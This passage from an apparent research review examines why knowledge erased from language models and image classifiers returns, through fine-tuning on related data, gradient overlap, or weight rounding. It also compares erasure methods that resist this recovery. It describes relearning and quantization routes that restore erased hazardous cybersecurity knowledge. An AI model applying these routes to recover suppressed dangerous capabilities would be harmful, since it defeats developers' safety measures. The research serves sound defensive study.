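### Why the wording matters

Erasure had mostly blocked the stock words that lead to the name ("The full name of the author is") rather than the name itself. The model's loss rose more on those words than on the names, and when the researchers supplied them, the erased model completed them with the right name about 90% of the time. Training on other authors' names restores the stock words, and the erased name then follows. This is directed recovery through a shared feature, but that feature is the wording of the answers. This pattern also resembles accidental forgetting in which new training mainly disrupts the first few tokens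 of an answer.

To remove this route, the researchers rephrased the questions in many forms before erasing them. This lowered the average similarity between the syntax set and the erased questions from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of erasure, no names returned during fine-tuning on the syntax set, and supplying the stock words no longer produced them either. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, scoring 0.31 on the retained authors instead of 0.16.

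Paraphrasing reduced the overlap with later training data and also extended the erasure to the names. Either change could explain why the names did not return.

Character-level similarity also can't provide a general threshold. The datasets in Hu and colleagues' benchmark had similarity scores between 0.18 and 0.22, slightly below the topic set that restored no names in TOFU. Yet they raised recovery scores. An auditor could use the measure to compare datasets for one erasure, but not to decide that a dataset is safe.

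The researchers repeated the comparison on knowledge from a model's main training. Training on questions about other fictional worlds, such as when Frodo Baggins's birthday is, restored answers about *Harry Potter*. Training on paragraphs about Harry had little effect, although they contained answers to five of the ten test questions. The comparison may have been unfair, because the questions gave the model practice in the format of the test.

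In another experiment, researchers erased part of a biochemistry article from a model, then trained the model on the same sentences with the key terms replaced by nonsense, so that an enzyme's "zinc ion" became a "baroque ion". This restored nearly all the lost answers after about 24 steps. Training on nonsense questions in the format of the test restored much less. Matching the form of the erased text therefore mattered more than matching the form of the test. But the altered passage still named the enzyme and kept several technical words, so it shared some of the erased text's topic as well as its syntax.

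### The gradient account

Topic and wording are both indirect measures of what training does to the weights. A fine-tuning step on new data moves the weights by −η∇L_new. To first order, this changes the loss on an erased item by

ΔL_erased ≈ −η ∇L_erased · ∇L_new

The effect of a training step on the erased item depends on the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the training loss and the erased item's loss, which is Hinton and Plaut's measure of transfer. If the cosine is positive, the step makes the erased item easier to produce, and if it is negative, the step suppresses the item further. For example, with gradients of length 2 and 5, a cosine of 0.3 and a step size of 0.01, one step lowers the erased item's loss by about 0.01 × 2 × 5 × 0.3 = 0.03.

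For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is again the product of the layer's inputs, a, and the gradients at its outputs, g, so the dot product splits into two factors:

∇L_erased · ∇L_new = (a_erased · a_new) × (g_erased · g_new)

To restore an erased item, the new training data must activate some of the same inputs as that item, and the errors on the new data must require some of the same corrections.

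This plausibly explains the TOFU result. Two questions asking for different authors' names activate similar features and need the same missing sentence. A question about an erased author's birthplace may activate features specific to that author, but its answer needs other words. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports measurements consistent with this explanation. In the erased models, the syntax set's activations and gradients were both closer to those of the test questions than the topic set's were. This held for all three erasure methods, but each comparison involved only two datasets, so these measurements can't show how closely recovery tracks gradient overlap in general.

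Predicting a whole training run takes more than one dot product, because each step changes the errors that drive the next. The tangent kernel is a table of dot products between the gradients of a network's outputs on different examples. If this table stays fixed during training, a researcher can calculate in advance how training will go, as in a linear network.

### Forecasting which facts return

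Fazel and colleagues used the tangent kernel to predict the recovery of individual facts. Their models store a row of numbers for each entity and each relation, and a fact's score depends only on the rows for its two entities and its relation. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie studied physics" both use Curie's row. Deleting her birthplace changes this row and damages the physics fact, so training that repairs the physics fact also tends to restore her birthplace.

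In one experiment, researchers forecast the recovery of 1,000 deleted facts and compared the forecasts with what happened in later training. The score recovered by an average of 0.003 for the fifth of the facts with the lowest forecasts and 0.459 for the fifth with the highest. Across all the facts, the correlation between forecast and recovery was 0.53, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.21. The forecasts therefore identified many of the facts that recovered strongly, but ranked the facts poorly overall. They also failed to predict the amount of recovery, averaging −0.009 when the actual average was 0.159.

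The test was hard because the forecast used an average over 32 random guesses at the training data instead of the actual data. The researchers had also chosen this model's edit to keep the predicted recovery low, which probably left less variation to predict.

Fazel and colleagues' erasure method predicts how later training will move each deleted fact, then adjusts the edit so that the fact should stay forgotten after that move. When they switched off the prediction and kept the depth of erasure similar, leakage (recovery beyond the comparison model's) rose from 0.0111 to 0.0250. Because this experiment changes the overlap between the edit and later training, it is stronger causal evidence than a correlation.

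New facts about the same entities can evidently restore deleted ones. In another test, Fazel and colleagues continued training on 6,000 true facts that none of the models had seen. Models erased with two existing methods still leaked 68% and 79% as much as they had after the usual training on about 40,000 facts.

To find which weights caused the recovery, the researchers copied one group of rows at a time from the further-trained model into the erased one. Copying the rows for entities in deleted facts reproduced 95% to 105% of the recovery, while copying the relation rows reproduced at most 5.4%. The recovery therefore didn't come mainly from the relation rows, but this doesn't narrow down the weights much, since 11,412 of the model's 14,541 entities appeared in at least one deleted fact.

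### Narrow suppression and unrelated data

Training on an unrelated subject can also restore a behaviour if the suppression relies on a narrow range of replies. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived a formula for how fine-tuning changes S, the probability that a model gives a desired kind of answer. For erasure, a desired answer is one that doesn't reveal the erased knowledge. In the simplest case, where the answer is one word and training adjusts each word's score separately, a small step changes S by

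ΔS ≈ η S(1 − S) [(a − b)·p − S‖a‖² + (1 − S)‖b‖²]

Here p lists the probability of each word in the training data. The list a gives the model's word probabilities when it gives the desired kind of answer, and b gives them when it does not. (This a is not the activations in the gradient formula.) Huang and colleagues call (a − b)·p the driving force, because it depends on the data. The remaining terms in the brackets are the rebound force, which depends on the model's current answers and how concentrated they are.

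Suppose an erased model withholds a fact 90% of the time, has only one way of stating it, and is trained on data that contain none of the words it uses to state or withhold the fact. If it always withholds the fact with the same stock reply, ‖a‖² is 1 and the brackets come to −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, so training weakens the suppression. If it uses ten different replies equally often, ‖a‖² is 0.1 and the brackets come to −0.09 + 0.1 = 0.01, so training hardly affects it. Fine-tuning lowers the score of every word that the model gives a high probability and the data don't contain, and the score of a single stock reply falls the most because that reply has most of the probability.

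The full formula multiplies these terms by entries of the tangent kernel. Unlike random drift, directed recovery therefore still requires the training and test prompts to have overlapping gradients, even if their subjects have nothing in common.

Huang and colleagues trained two language models to answer harmful requests safely, using four datasets that ranged from one fixed template to answers in many styles. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. The models started out equally safe, but those trained on narrower safety data lost their safety faster.

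This matches the prediction, but the researchers had already fine-tuned these models on Alpaca before the safety training. The safety training may have disturbed the models' answers to ordinary instructions, and repairing those answers could have undone the safety training, as such repairs undo an edit in a linear network. Huang and colleagues didn't measure the two forces, and they describe the experiments only as "consistency evidence".

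A result in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* also fits the prediction. Models trained to answer "I don't know" or to refuse regained nearly all the erased names within a few steps of training on the syntax set, while models erased by gradient ascent were more resistant to relearning. A stock refusal is a very narrow form of suppression, but nobody tested whether its narrowness caused the quick recovery.

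Huang and colleagues limit their account to knowledge that a model gained in fine-tuning and to erasure methods that directly change the probabilities of words. Their account doesn't cover representation misdirection, which trains a model to push its activations on the erased material towards a chosen vector, often a random one. This gap is significant because Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond forgetting* that representation misdirection may not truly erase knowledge and that relearning can bring the knowledge back.

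### Edits that later data cannot reach

The same training data can restore the answers erased by one edit but not those erased by another. Chen and colleagues erased some TOFU authors from a Llama model with about one billion weights, then fine-tuned it on questions about the retained authors. The table gives an extraction score, which is higher when the model can reproduce more of the erased answers. The last column shows the results when the training data also included the erased authors.

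| Erasure method | After erasure | Then retained authors | Then retained and erased authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.441 |
| Representation misdirection | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |
| Selective pruning | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.237 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.201 |
| Control, never trained on the erased authors | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |

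The control's score didn't rise after training on the retained authors, so this training added no knowledge of the erased authors. It still restored a good deal of that knowledge after erasure by the three methods based on gradient training. The data differed from the erased material in topic but shared its question-and-answer format, which fits the syntax result. Some of the recovery probably also came from repairing general damage, since the same training raised the gradient-ascent model's score for general ability from 0.20 to 0.60.

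The two pruning methods set selected weights to zero and lost much less of their effect. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the activation factor in the gradient, because training can't change a weight whose input is inactive on the new data. Forget-retain pruning removes weights whose inputs are much more active on the erased material than on the retained material, so later training on retained material should hardly change them. However, part of the resistance may be more general, because the pruned models also regained less general ability, reaching about 0.52 after training on retained authors, compared with 0.60 for the others.

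The contrast is clearer for hazardous cybersecurity knowledge in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Fine-tuning on retained material restored about 70% of the accuracy that representation misdirection had removed, but none of what either pruning method had removed. Selective pruning had lowered the model's general knowledge score by only about two points, so severe damage to the model can't explain why the hazardous knowledge didn't return. But selective pruning had also removed less of that knowledge, lowering accuracy from 58% to 52%.

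Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a score that compares the location of an edit with the activations on erased and retained data. Across 30 erased models, higher scores correlated with less recovery (rank correlation −0.78). They calculated this for training data that included the erased authors, where their argument is weaker because such data reactivate the silent inputs. The score mainly separates pruning from gradient training. Among the gradient-training methods, representation misdirection had the highest average score but also the greatest recovery.

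An edit to a linear network lasts if it leaves the answers to all later data unchanged. Fazel and colleagues tried to meet this condition by removing from each erasing step the part that would change the scores of retained facts. This lowered leakage from 0.0250 to 0.0158 in their erasure procedure with its forecast of later training switched off. A similar constraint barely changed the leakage of an existing erasure method, which went from 0.047 to 0.046 in one type of model and from 0.065 to 0.067 in another.

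These edits were not fully invisible to later training, which included new facts the developer couldn't use when choosing them. The gradients also change as the weights move, so an edit that is invisible at first may become visible. The results support the claim that meeting the condition reduces recovery, but a developer who knows only the retained data can't guarantee that the condition will be met.

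The evidence from image generators is less direct. In *Unstable Unlearning*, the erased automobiles returned when the test prompt asked for an airplane. This suggests that the erased concept overlapped with the prompt, not with the fine-tuning data.

### Directions that many texts share

Erasure may be especially easy to reverse when it changes features common to a wide range of texts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured a Llama model's activations on erased material and divided them into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation. Erasure changed the activations mainly along these components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along the minor components.

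Their approximate formula for the share of the change that relearning reverses along component k is

1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where σ_k² is the variance along the component, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If training reverses 90% of the change along one component, it reverses only about 2% along another with a hundredth of the variance.

This could explain why loosely related data sometimes restore erased behaviour, since training on many kinds of text would affect the same dominant components. Xiao and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They used Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains the model on part of the erased data, and their formula assumes that the new data vary along the same main directions as the erased data.

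Their attempt to erase along minor components gave mixed results. Compared with ordinary representation misdirection, targeting minor components lowered accuracy on held-back cybersecurity questions after relearning only from 54.6% to 53.9%. When combined with a technique that removes dominant components from the gradients, it lowered accuracy from 50.5% to 43.3%. Avoiding the dominant components therefore seems to help only if the weight updates avoid them too.

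### Which similarity predicts recovery

Gradient overlap is the best candidate for the resemblance that matters, because it explains why topic matters in one kind of model and wording in another. In a knowledge graph, facts about the same person share that person's row, so their gradients overlap. In the TOFU models, erasure had mainly damaged a common sentence, so data that repaired the sentence worked better than data about the same authors. Training can directly push the edited weights toward recovery only if the activations overlap, and the errors must also require similar corrections.

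Even so, gradient overlap measured before training only roughly predicts the effects of a long training run, as the weak ranking of individual facts shows. An auditor could reasonably use it to choose which datasets to fine-tune on, but a low value doesn't prove that an erasure will last.

None of these experiments matched the lengths of the weight updates from different datasets, so random drift could still explain some of the recovery. A better test would use one dataset that resembles the erased text but has little gradient overlap with it, and another that looks unrelated but has a large overlap. Copies of the same erased model would be trained on each dataset until their updates were equally long, and a model that never had the knowledge would receive the same training as a control. If recovery comes from random drift, it should be equal for the two datasets, but if it is directed, it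 should be greater for the one with the larger gradient overlap.

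## Whether closeness to the original weights predicts recovery

Random drift can explain recovery only if erased models stay close to the original weights. If so, models whose weights moved further during erasure should recover less, which can be tested.

Directed recovery often leads to the same prediction. In the two-weight linear network, fine-tuning on (0.6, 0.8) cancels 36% of both the edit (−1, 0) and the edit (−2, 0), but it leaves a squared error on the erased item of 0.41 for the first and 1.64 for the second. A longer edit in the same direction therefore leaves the behaviour further from recovery. This is why both explanations fit the distilled networks in Kodama and colleagues' experiment, which were far from the originals and hardly ever recovered.

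Distance from the original weights predicts recovery poorly when edits point in different directions. The edits (−1, 0), (−1, 0.75) and (−1, −1.33) have lengths of 1, 1.25 and 1.67, but the same fine-tuning completely removes only the longest.

### Forgotten photographs

The best evidence that distance matters comes from image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a network with about 11 million weights to sort 50,000 small photographs into ten classes, then erased 500 of the airplane photographs from the network. They chose unusual airplanes because a network can usually recognise a typical one without having seen it. A model retrained from scratch without the 500 photographs classified slightly under half of them correctly, and many erasure methods brought the original network down to about the same score.

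The researchers then trained the erased networks for ten more passes through the retained photographs. For several methods, accuracy on the erased photographs rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. The retrained model stayed near 50% after the same training, so the erased networks had recovered their lost accuracy rather than learned it from the retained photographs.

Training on new photographs from the same ten classes restored less than training on the retained photographs did. Stone and Jupp's result for new associations would suggest this, since the original weights already fitted the retained photographs closely. But the difference was small, and the two kinds of training may have moved the weights by different amounts.

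The methods that were easiest to reverse had moved the weights least. Among the existing methods, those that best resisted reversal had moved the weights further, by training on the retained photographs while shrinking the weights. But the kind of edit could matter as well as the distance moved, since shrinking the weights made relearning harmful in Stone and Jupp's linear networks.

Siddiqui and colleagues also tested networks whose weights lie on the straight line between the original and erased weights. If accuracy drops partway along the line, a barrier separates the two models. They found a barrier for the retrained model and for some resistant methods, but none for a method that was easy to reverse. A method designed to create a barrier without moving the weights far gave less protection, so distance was the more reliable predictor of recovery.

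### Pushing the weights away

Siddiqui and colleagues used these findings to design erasure methods that deliberately increase the distance. One of them minimises

L_retain(w) − λ‖w − w0‖

where λ sets how strongly training pushes the weights away from the original. Another adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then trains on the retained photographs. In a network of this size, the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66.

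The table compares the noise method with an older method that trains on the retained photographs with weight decay, which shrinks the weights. It shows accuracy on the erased photographs after erasure and after ten more training passes through the retained photographs.

| Training passes during erasure | Weight decay, after erasure | Weight decay, after further training | Noise, after erasure | Noise, after further training |
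|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 43.5% | 61.1% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 52.8% | 61.4% |
| 50 | 60.0% | 82.2% | 50.5% | 59.6% |
| 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 45.8% | 58.6% |

The noise method worked after a single pass, while weight decay needed many. Neither prevented recovery entirely. After 100 passes, accuracy still rose by 13 points with noise and 24 with weight decay. Noise caused the forgetting here, as in Hinton and Plaut's work, so the method's success doesn't support the idea that random drift restores erased behaviour.

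The most resistant methods generally had the lowest accuracy on new photographs, so part of their resistance may come from general damage to the networks. After one pass of erasure and the further training, the noisy network classified 90.1% of new photographs correctly, compared with 93.7% for the weight-decay network.

The distance-maximising method also failed in one test. When the researchers used the same settings in a network with about 21 million weights, further training easily reversed the erasure. They suspect that the settings were wrong for the larger network.

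*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports the same association between distance and resistance in language models. Its method changed the weights more than two alternatives did, especially in the later layers, and the resulting models were more resistant to relearning. But the method also directly targeted the models' internal representations, which could explain the resistance even if distance had no effect.

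### Damage that training cannot undo

A model can also be close to the original in its activations. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared layers before and after erasure using several similarity measures. One, centred kernel alignment, compares which inputs produce similar activations in each version of a layer. Unlike weight distance, it doesn't change when the neurons are reordered.

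In one experiment, a language model with six billion weights was given 100 successive erasure requests and trained on random labels for each. The experiment was run at two learning rates, one ten times the other.

| Learning rate | Erased material, after erasure | Erased material, after relearning | Retained material, after erasure | Retained material, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 0.4% | 80.5% | 0.7% | 65.3% |
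| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% |

The original model scored 78.9% on the erased material and 65.5% on the retained material. After erasure, the two damaged models performed almost the same on behavioural tests, but only one recovered. Xu and colleagues found that internal structure largely survived when erasure was reversible and changed much more when it was not.

This result agrees with the idea that nearby models recover more easily, since a higher learning rate usually moves the weights further. But the model that failed to recover had lost almost everything, not just the erased material, which Xu and colleagues define as general collapse rather than successful erasure. Their test of reversibility also allows retraining on the erased material, so it doesn't distinguish relearning from restoration.

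### How rounding can cancel an edit

Developers often round a model's weights so that it takes up less memory, which is called quantization. Simple rounding replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ)

All the weights that round to the same value form a bin. With N bits, the width of a bin, or step, is the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 2^(N−1). A 4-bit step is therefore 16 times as large as an 8-bit step.

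Suppose the rounding step is 0.1. If erasure raises one weight from 0.31 to 0.33, both values round to 0.3 and the edit disappears. If it raises another from 0.34 to 0.36, these round to 0.3 and 0.4, so the edit grows from 0.02 to 0.1.

If every weight stays in its bin, rounding the erased model gives exactly the same network as rounding the original. The change made by rounding is then

U = −E + (Q(w0) − w0)

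The first term cancels the edit completely, and the second is the rounding error of the original model, which is usually much larger than the edit. With a step of 0.1 and weights spread evenly across the bins, a typical error is about 0.03, roughly a thousand times the size of a 0.00003 edit. Rounding is therefore a small change only in the sense that the model still works afterwards. If the error is unrelated to the edit, the reversal fraction is close to 1 but the parallel fraction is tiny.

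*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that rounding a model's weights can bring erased text back. Across erasure methods that protect retained material, models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

One test used gradient ascent to erase the *Harry Potter* novels from a model, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text. The score for reproducing the books word for word fell from 99.8 to 13.0, then rose to 75.6 after 4-bit rounding. The original model scored 85.3 after rounding. A model trained without the novels scored 14.3 before rounding and 13.6 after, so rounding didn't create the knowledge.

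Rounding also reversed the side effects of erasure. In a model made to forget news articles, the score for retained knowledge rose from 33.3 to 48.8, close to the 48.2 of the rounded original model. This supports cancellation, since undoing the edit should restore everything the edit damaged.

### Counting the weights that change bin

In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured how often an edit moves weights into a different bin. They erased news articles from a language model with seven billion weights, which changed the weights by 0.00003 on average and left 83% of them exactly the same. The table shows the share of weights that stayed in the same bin when the whole model used the same step.

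| Precision | Step | Weights in the same bin |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.000065 | 87.19% |
| 8 bits | 0.0167 | 99.19% |
| 4 bits | 0.268 | 100.00% |

These shares may overstate how much of the edit rounding cancels, because a weight that changes bin moves by a whole step. Suppose the step is 0.1, every edit is 0.02 and the weights are spread evenly across their bins. One weight in five then crosses a boundary and moves by 0.1, so the average movement is still 0.02. In that case, rounding acts more like noise added to the erased model, and any recovery would be closer to the kind described by the curvature argument for random drift.

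Cancellation requires most weights to lie far from a bin boundary. This can happen when a few large weights set the step and most of the others are near zero, in the middle of a bin. Mishra and Mehreen's figures suggest that at least some cancellation occurred. With evenly spread weights, about 0.011% should have changed bin at 4 bits, but the measured share rounds to zero and must be below 0.005%. More than half of the average edit was therefore lost. However, deployed models usually have a separate step for each small group of weights, which makes cancellation less likely.

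Adding random noise with the same norm as the rounding error would help to show whether rounding restores the text by cancelling the edit or through random drift. If the noise restored the text less often than rounding does, the recovery would depend on cancelling the edit. Rounding would then be a small change that restores behaviour, but not an example of random drift.

### Edits designed to survive rounding

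One way to make an edit survive rounding is to make larger changes to fewer weights. If an edit of fixed length is confined to a tenth of the weights, each change is about three times as large. Zhang and colleagues selected the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the erased material and trained only those, at a higher learning rate. In the *Harry Potter* test, the word-for-word score was 16.6 before 4-bit rounding and 16.4 after, but the score for retained knowledge after rounding was 35.5, compared with 51.3 for the ordinary edit.

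Mishra and Mehreen instead required the erased model's output scores to differ from the original's by a minimum amount. Their results give little support to this method. Without this requirement, the score for reproducing the news articles rose from 0 to 24.4 after 4-bit rounding. With it, the score rose from 0 to 24.2 in the best version and to over 30 in most of the others. A large change in the output doesn't require a large change in any one weight. If 4,096 weights each change by 0.00003 and all their inputs are 1, the output can change by 0.12.

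In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) restricted the edit to LoRA adapters, which allow higher learning rates, and merged them into the model before rounding. In one *Harry Potter* test, 4-bit rounding lowered the word-for-word score from 22.7 to 20.3 and barely changed the score for retained knowledge.

Their ordinary edits, however, also survived rounding. A gradient-ascent edit similar to Zhang and colleagues' kept its word-for-word score at zero after 4-bit rounding, and most of the other scores for unwanted material fell or barely changed. The adapters therefore mainly helped the model retain other knowledge after rounding, rather than preventing a large recovery. Zhang and colleagues got different results with similar methods on the same model and books, which shows that recovery by rounding depends on how the developer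 tunes the edit.

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, edited only layers with large gradients on the erased material and small gradients on the retained material. They report that less of the erased material returned after rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits than with competing methods. This choice of layers concentrates the edit, which could help it survive rounding, and may also reduce its overlap with later training, which could help it survive fine-tuning.

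Resistance to rounding does not guarantee resistance to training. Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers regained accuracy on the erased photographs when trained further, but rounding their weights to fewer bits hardly changed that accuracy until the whole model collapsed at around eight bits. The edits were evidently large enough to survive any rounding that left the classifier working.

### Separating distance from overlap

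Distance from the original weights does not consistently predict recovery across erasure methods in language models. Chen and colleagues erased a tenth of the invented authors in TOFU from two Llama models, then trained the models on the other authors. The table gives how far each edit moved the weights and how much the extraction score later rose. Negative preference optimisation is similar to gradient ascent, but its updates shrink as the model forgets.

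| Method | Length, 1 billion weights | Rise | Length, 3 billion weights | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.77 | 0.189 | 1.26 | 0.290 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 1.07 | 0.190 | 2.56 | 0.027 |
| Representation misdirection | 1.26 | 0.235 | 3.08 | 0.024 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.31 | 0.359 | 2.04 | 0.401 |
| Control, never trained on the erased authors | 3.26 | −0.001 | 5.28 | 0.001 |

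Longer edits recovered more in the smaller model, although closeness to the original weights would predict that they recover less. In the larger model, the two longest edits recovered least. Gradient ascent is a special case because later training also had to repair the models' general ability.

The controls show that a model can lack the knowledge even when its weights are close to the original's. The smaller control was at a distance of 3.26 from the original and gained nothing from the training, while pruned models at distances of more than 100 still recovered slightly.

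Across 30 erased models, those with longer edits tended to recover less (rank correlation −0.36). This correlation weakened to −0.10 when Chen and colleagues left out their own pruning method, whereas the correlation between recovery and their score based on the edit's location only weakened from −0.78 to −0.74.

A model can even move away from its original weights without any erasure. Chen and colleagues added random noise with a length of 404 to an intact Qwen model, close to the 443 of one of their pruning edits. Accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Further training didn't raise it, but the noise had left most of the knowledge in place.

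Chen and colleagues compared two pruning methods that choose different weights, at nearly the same distance from the original weights. At a distance of about 88, the extraction score rose by 0.173 after selective pruning and by 0.079 after forget-retain pruning. At about 121, the rises were 0.144 and 0.049. The choice of weights therefore mattered even when distance was nearly equal. But forget-retain pruning also erased more deeply and did more general damage, either of which could have slowed recovery.

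They also varied the distance while keeping the same rule for choosing weights, which comes closest to holding overlap fixed. As they pruned more weights, the length of the edit grew from 61 to 178, and the extraction score rose less after training on retained authors (0.026, down from 0.055). Longer edits lasted better, but the score for general ability just after erasure fell from 0.54 to 0.14. Distance may still matter when overlap is fixed, but this comparison can't separate its effect from the effects of deeper erasure or severe damage to the model.
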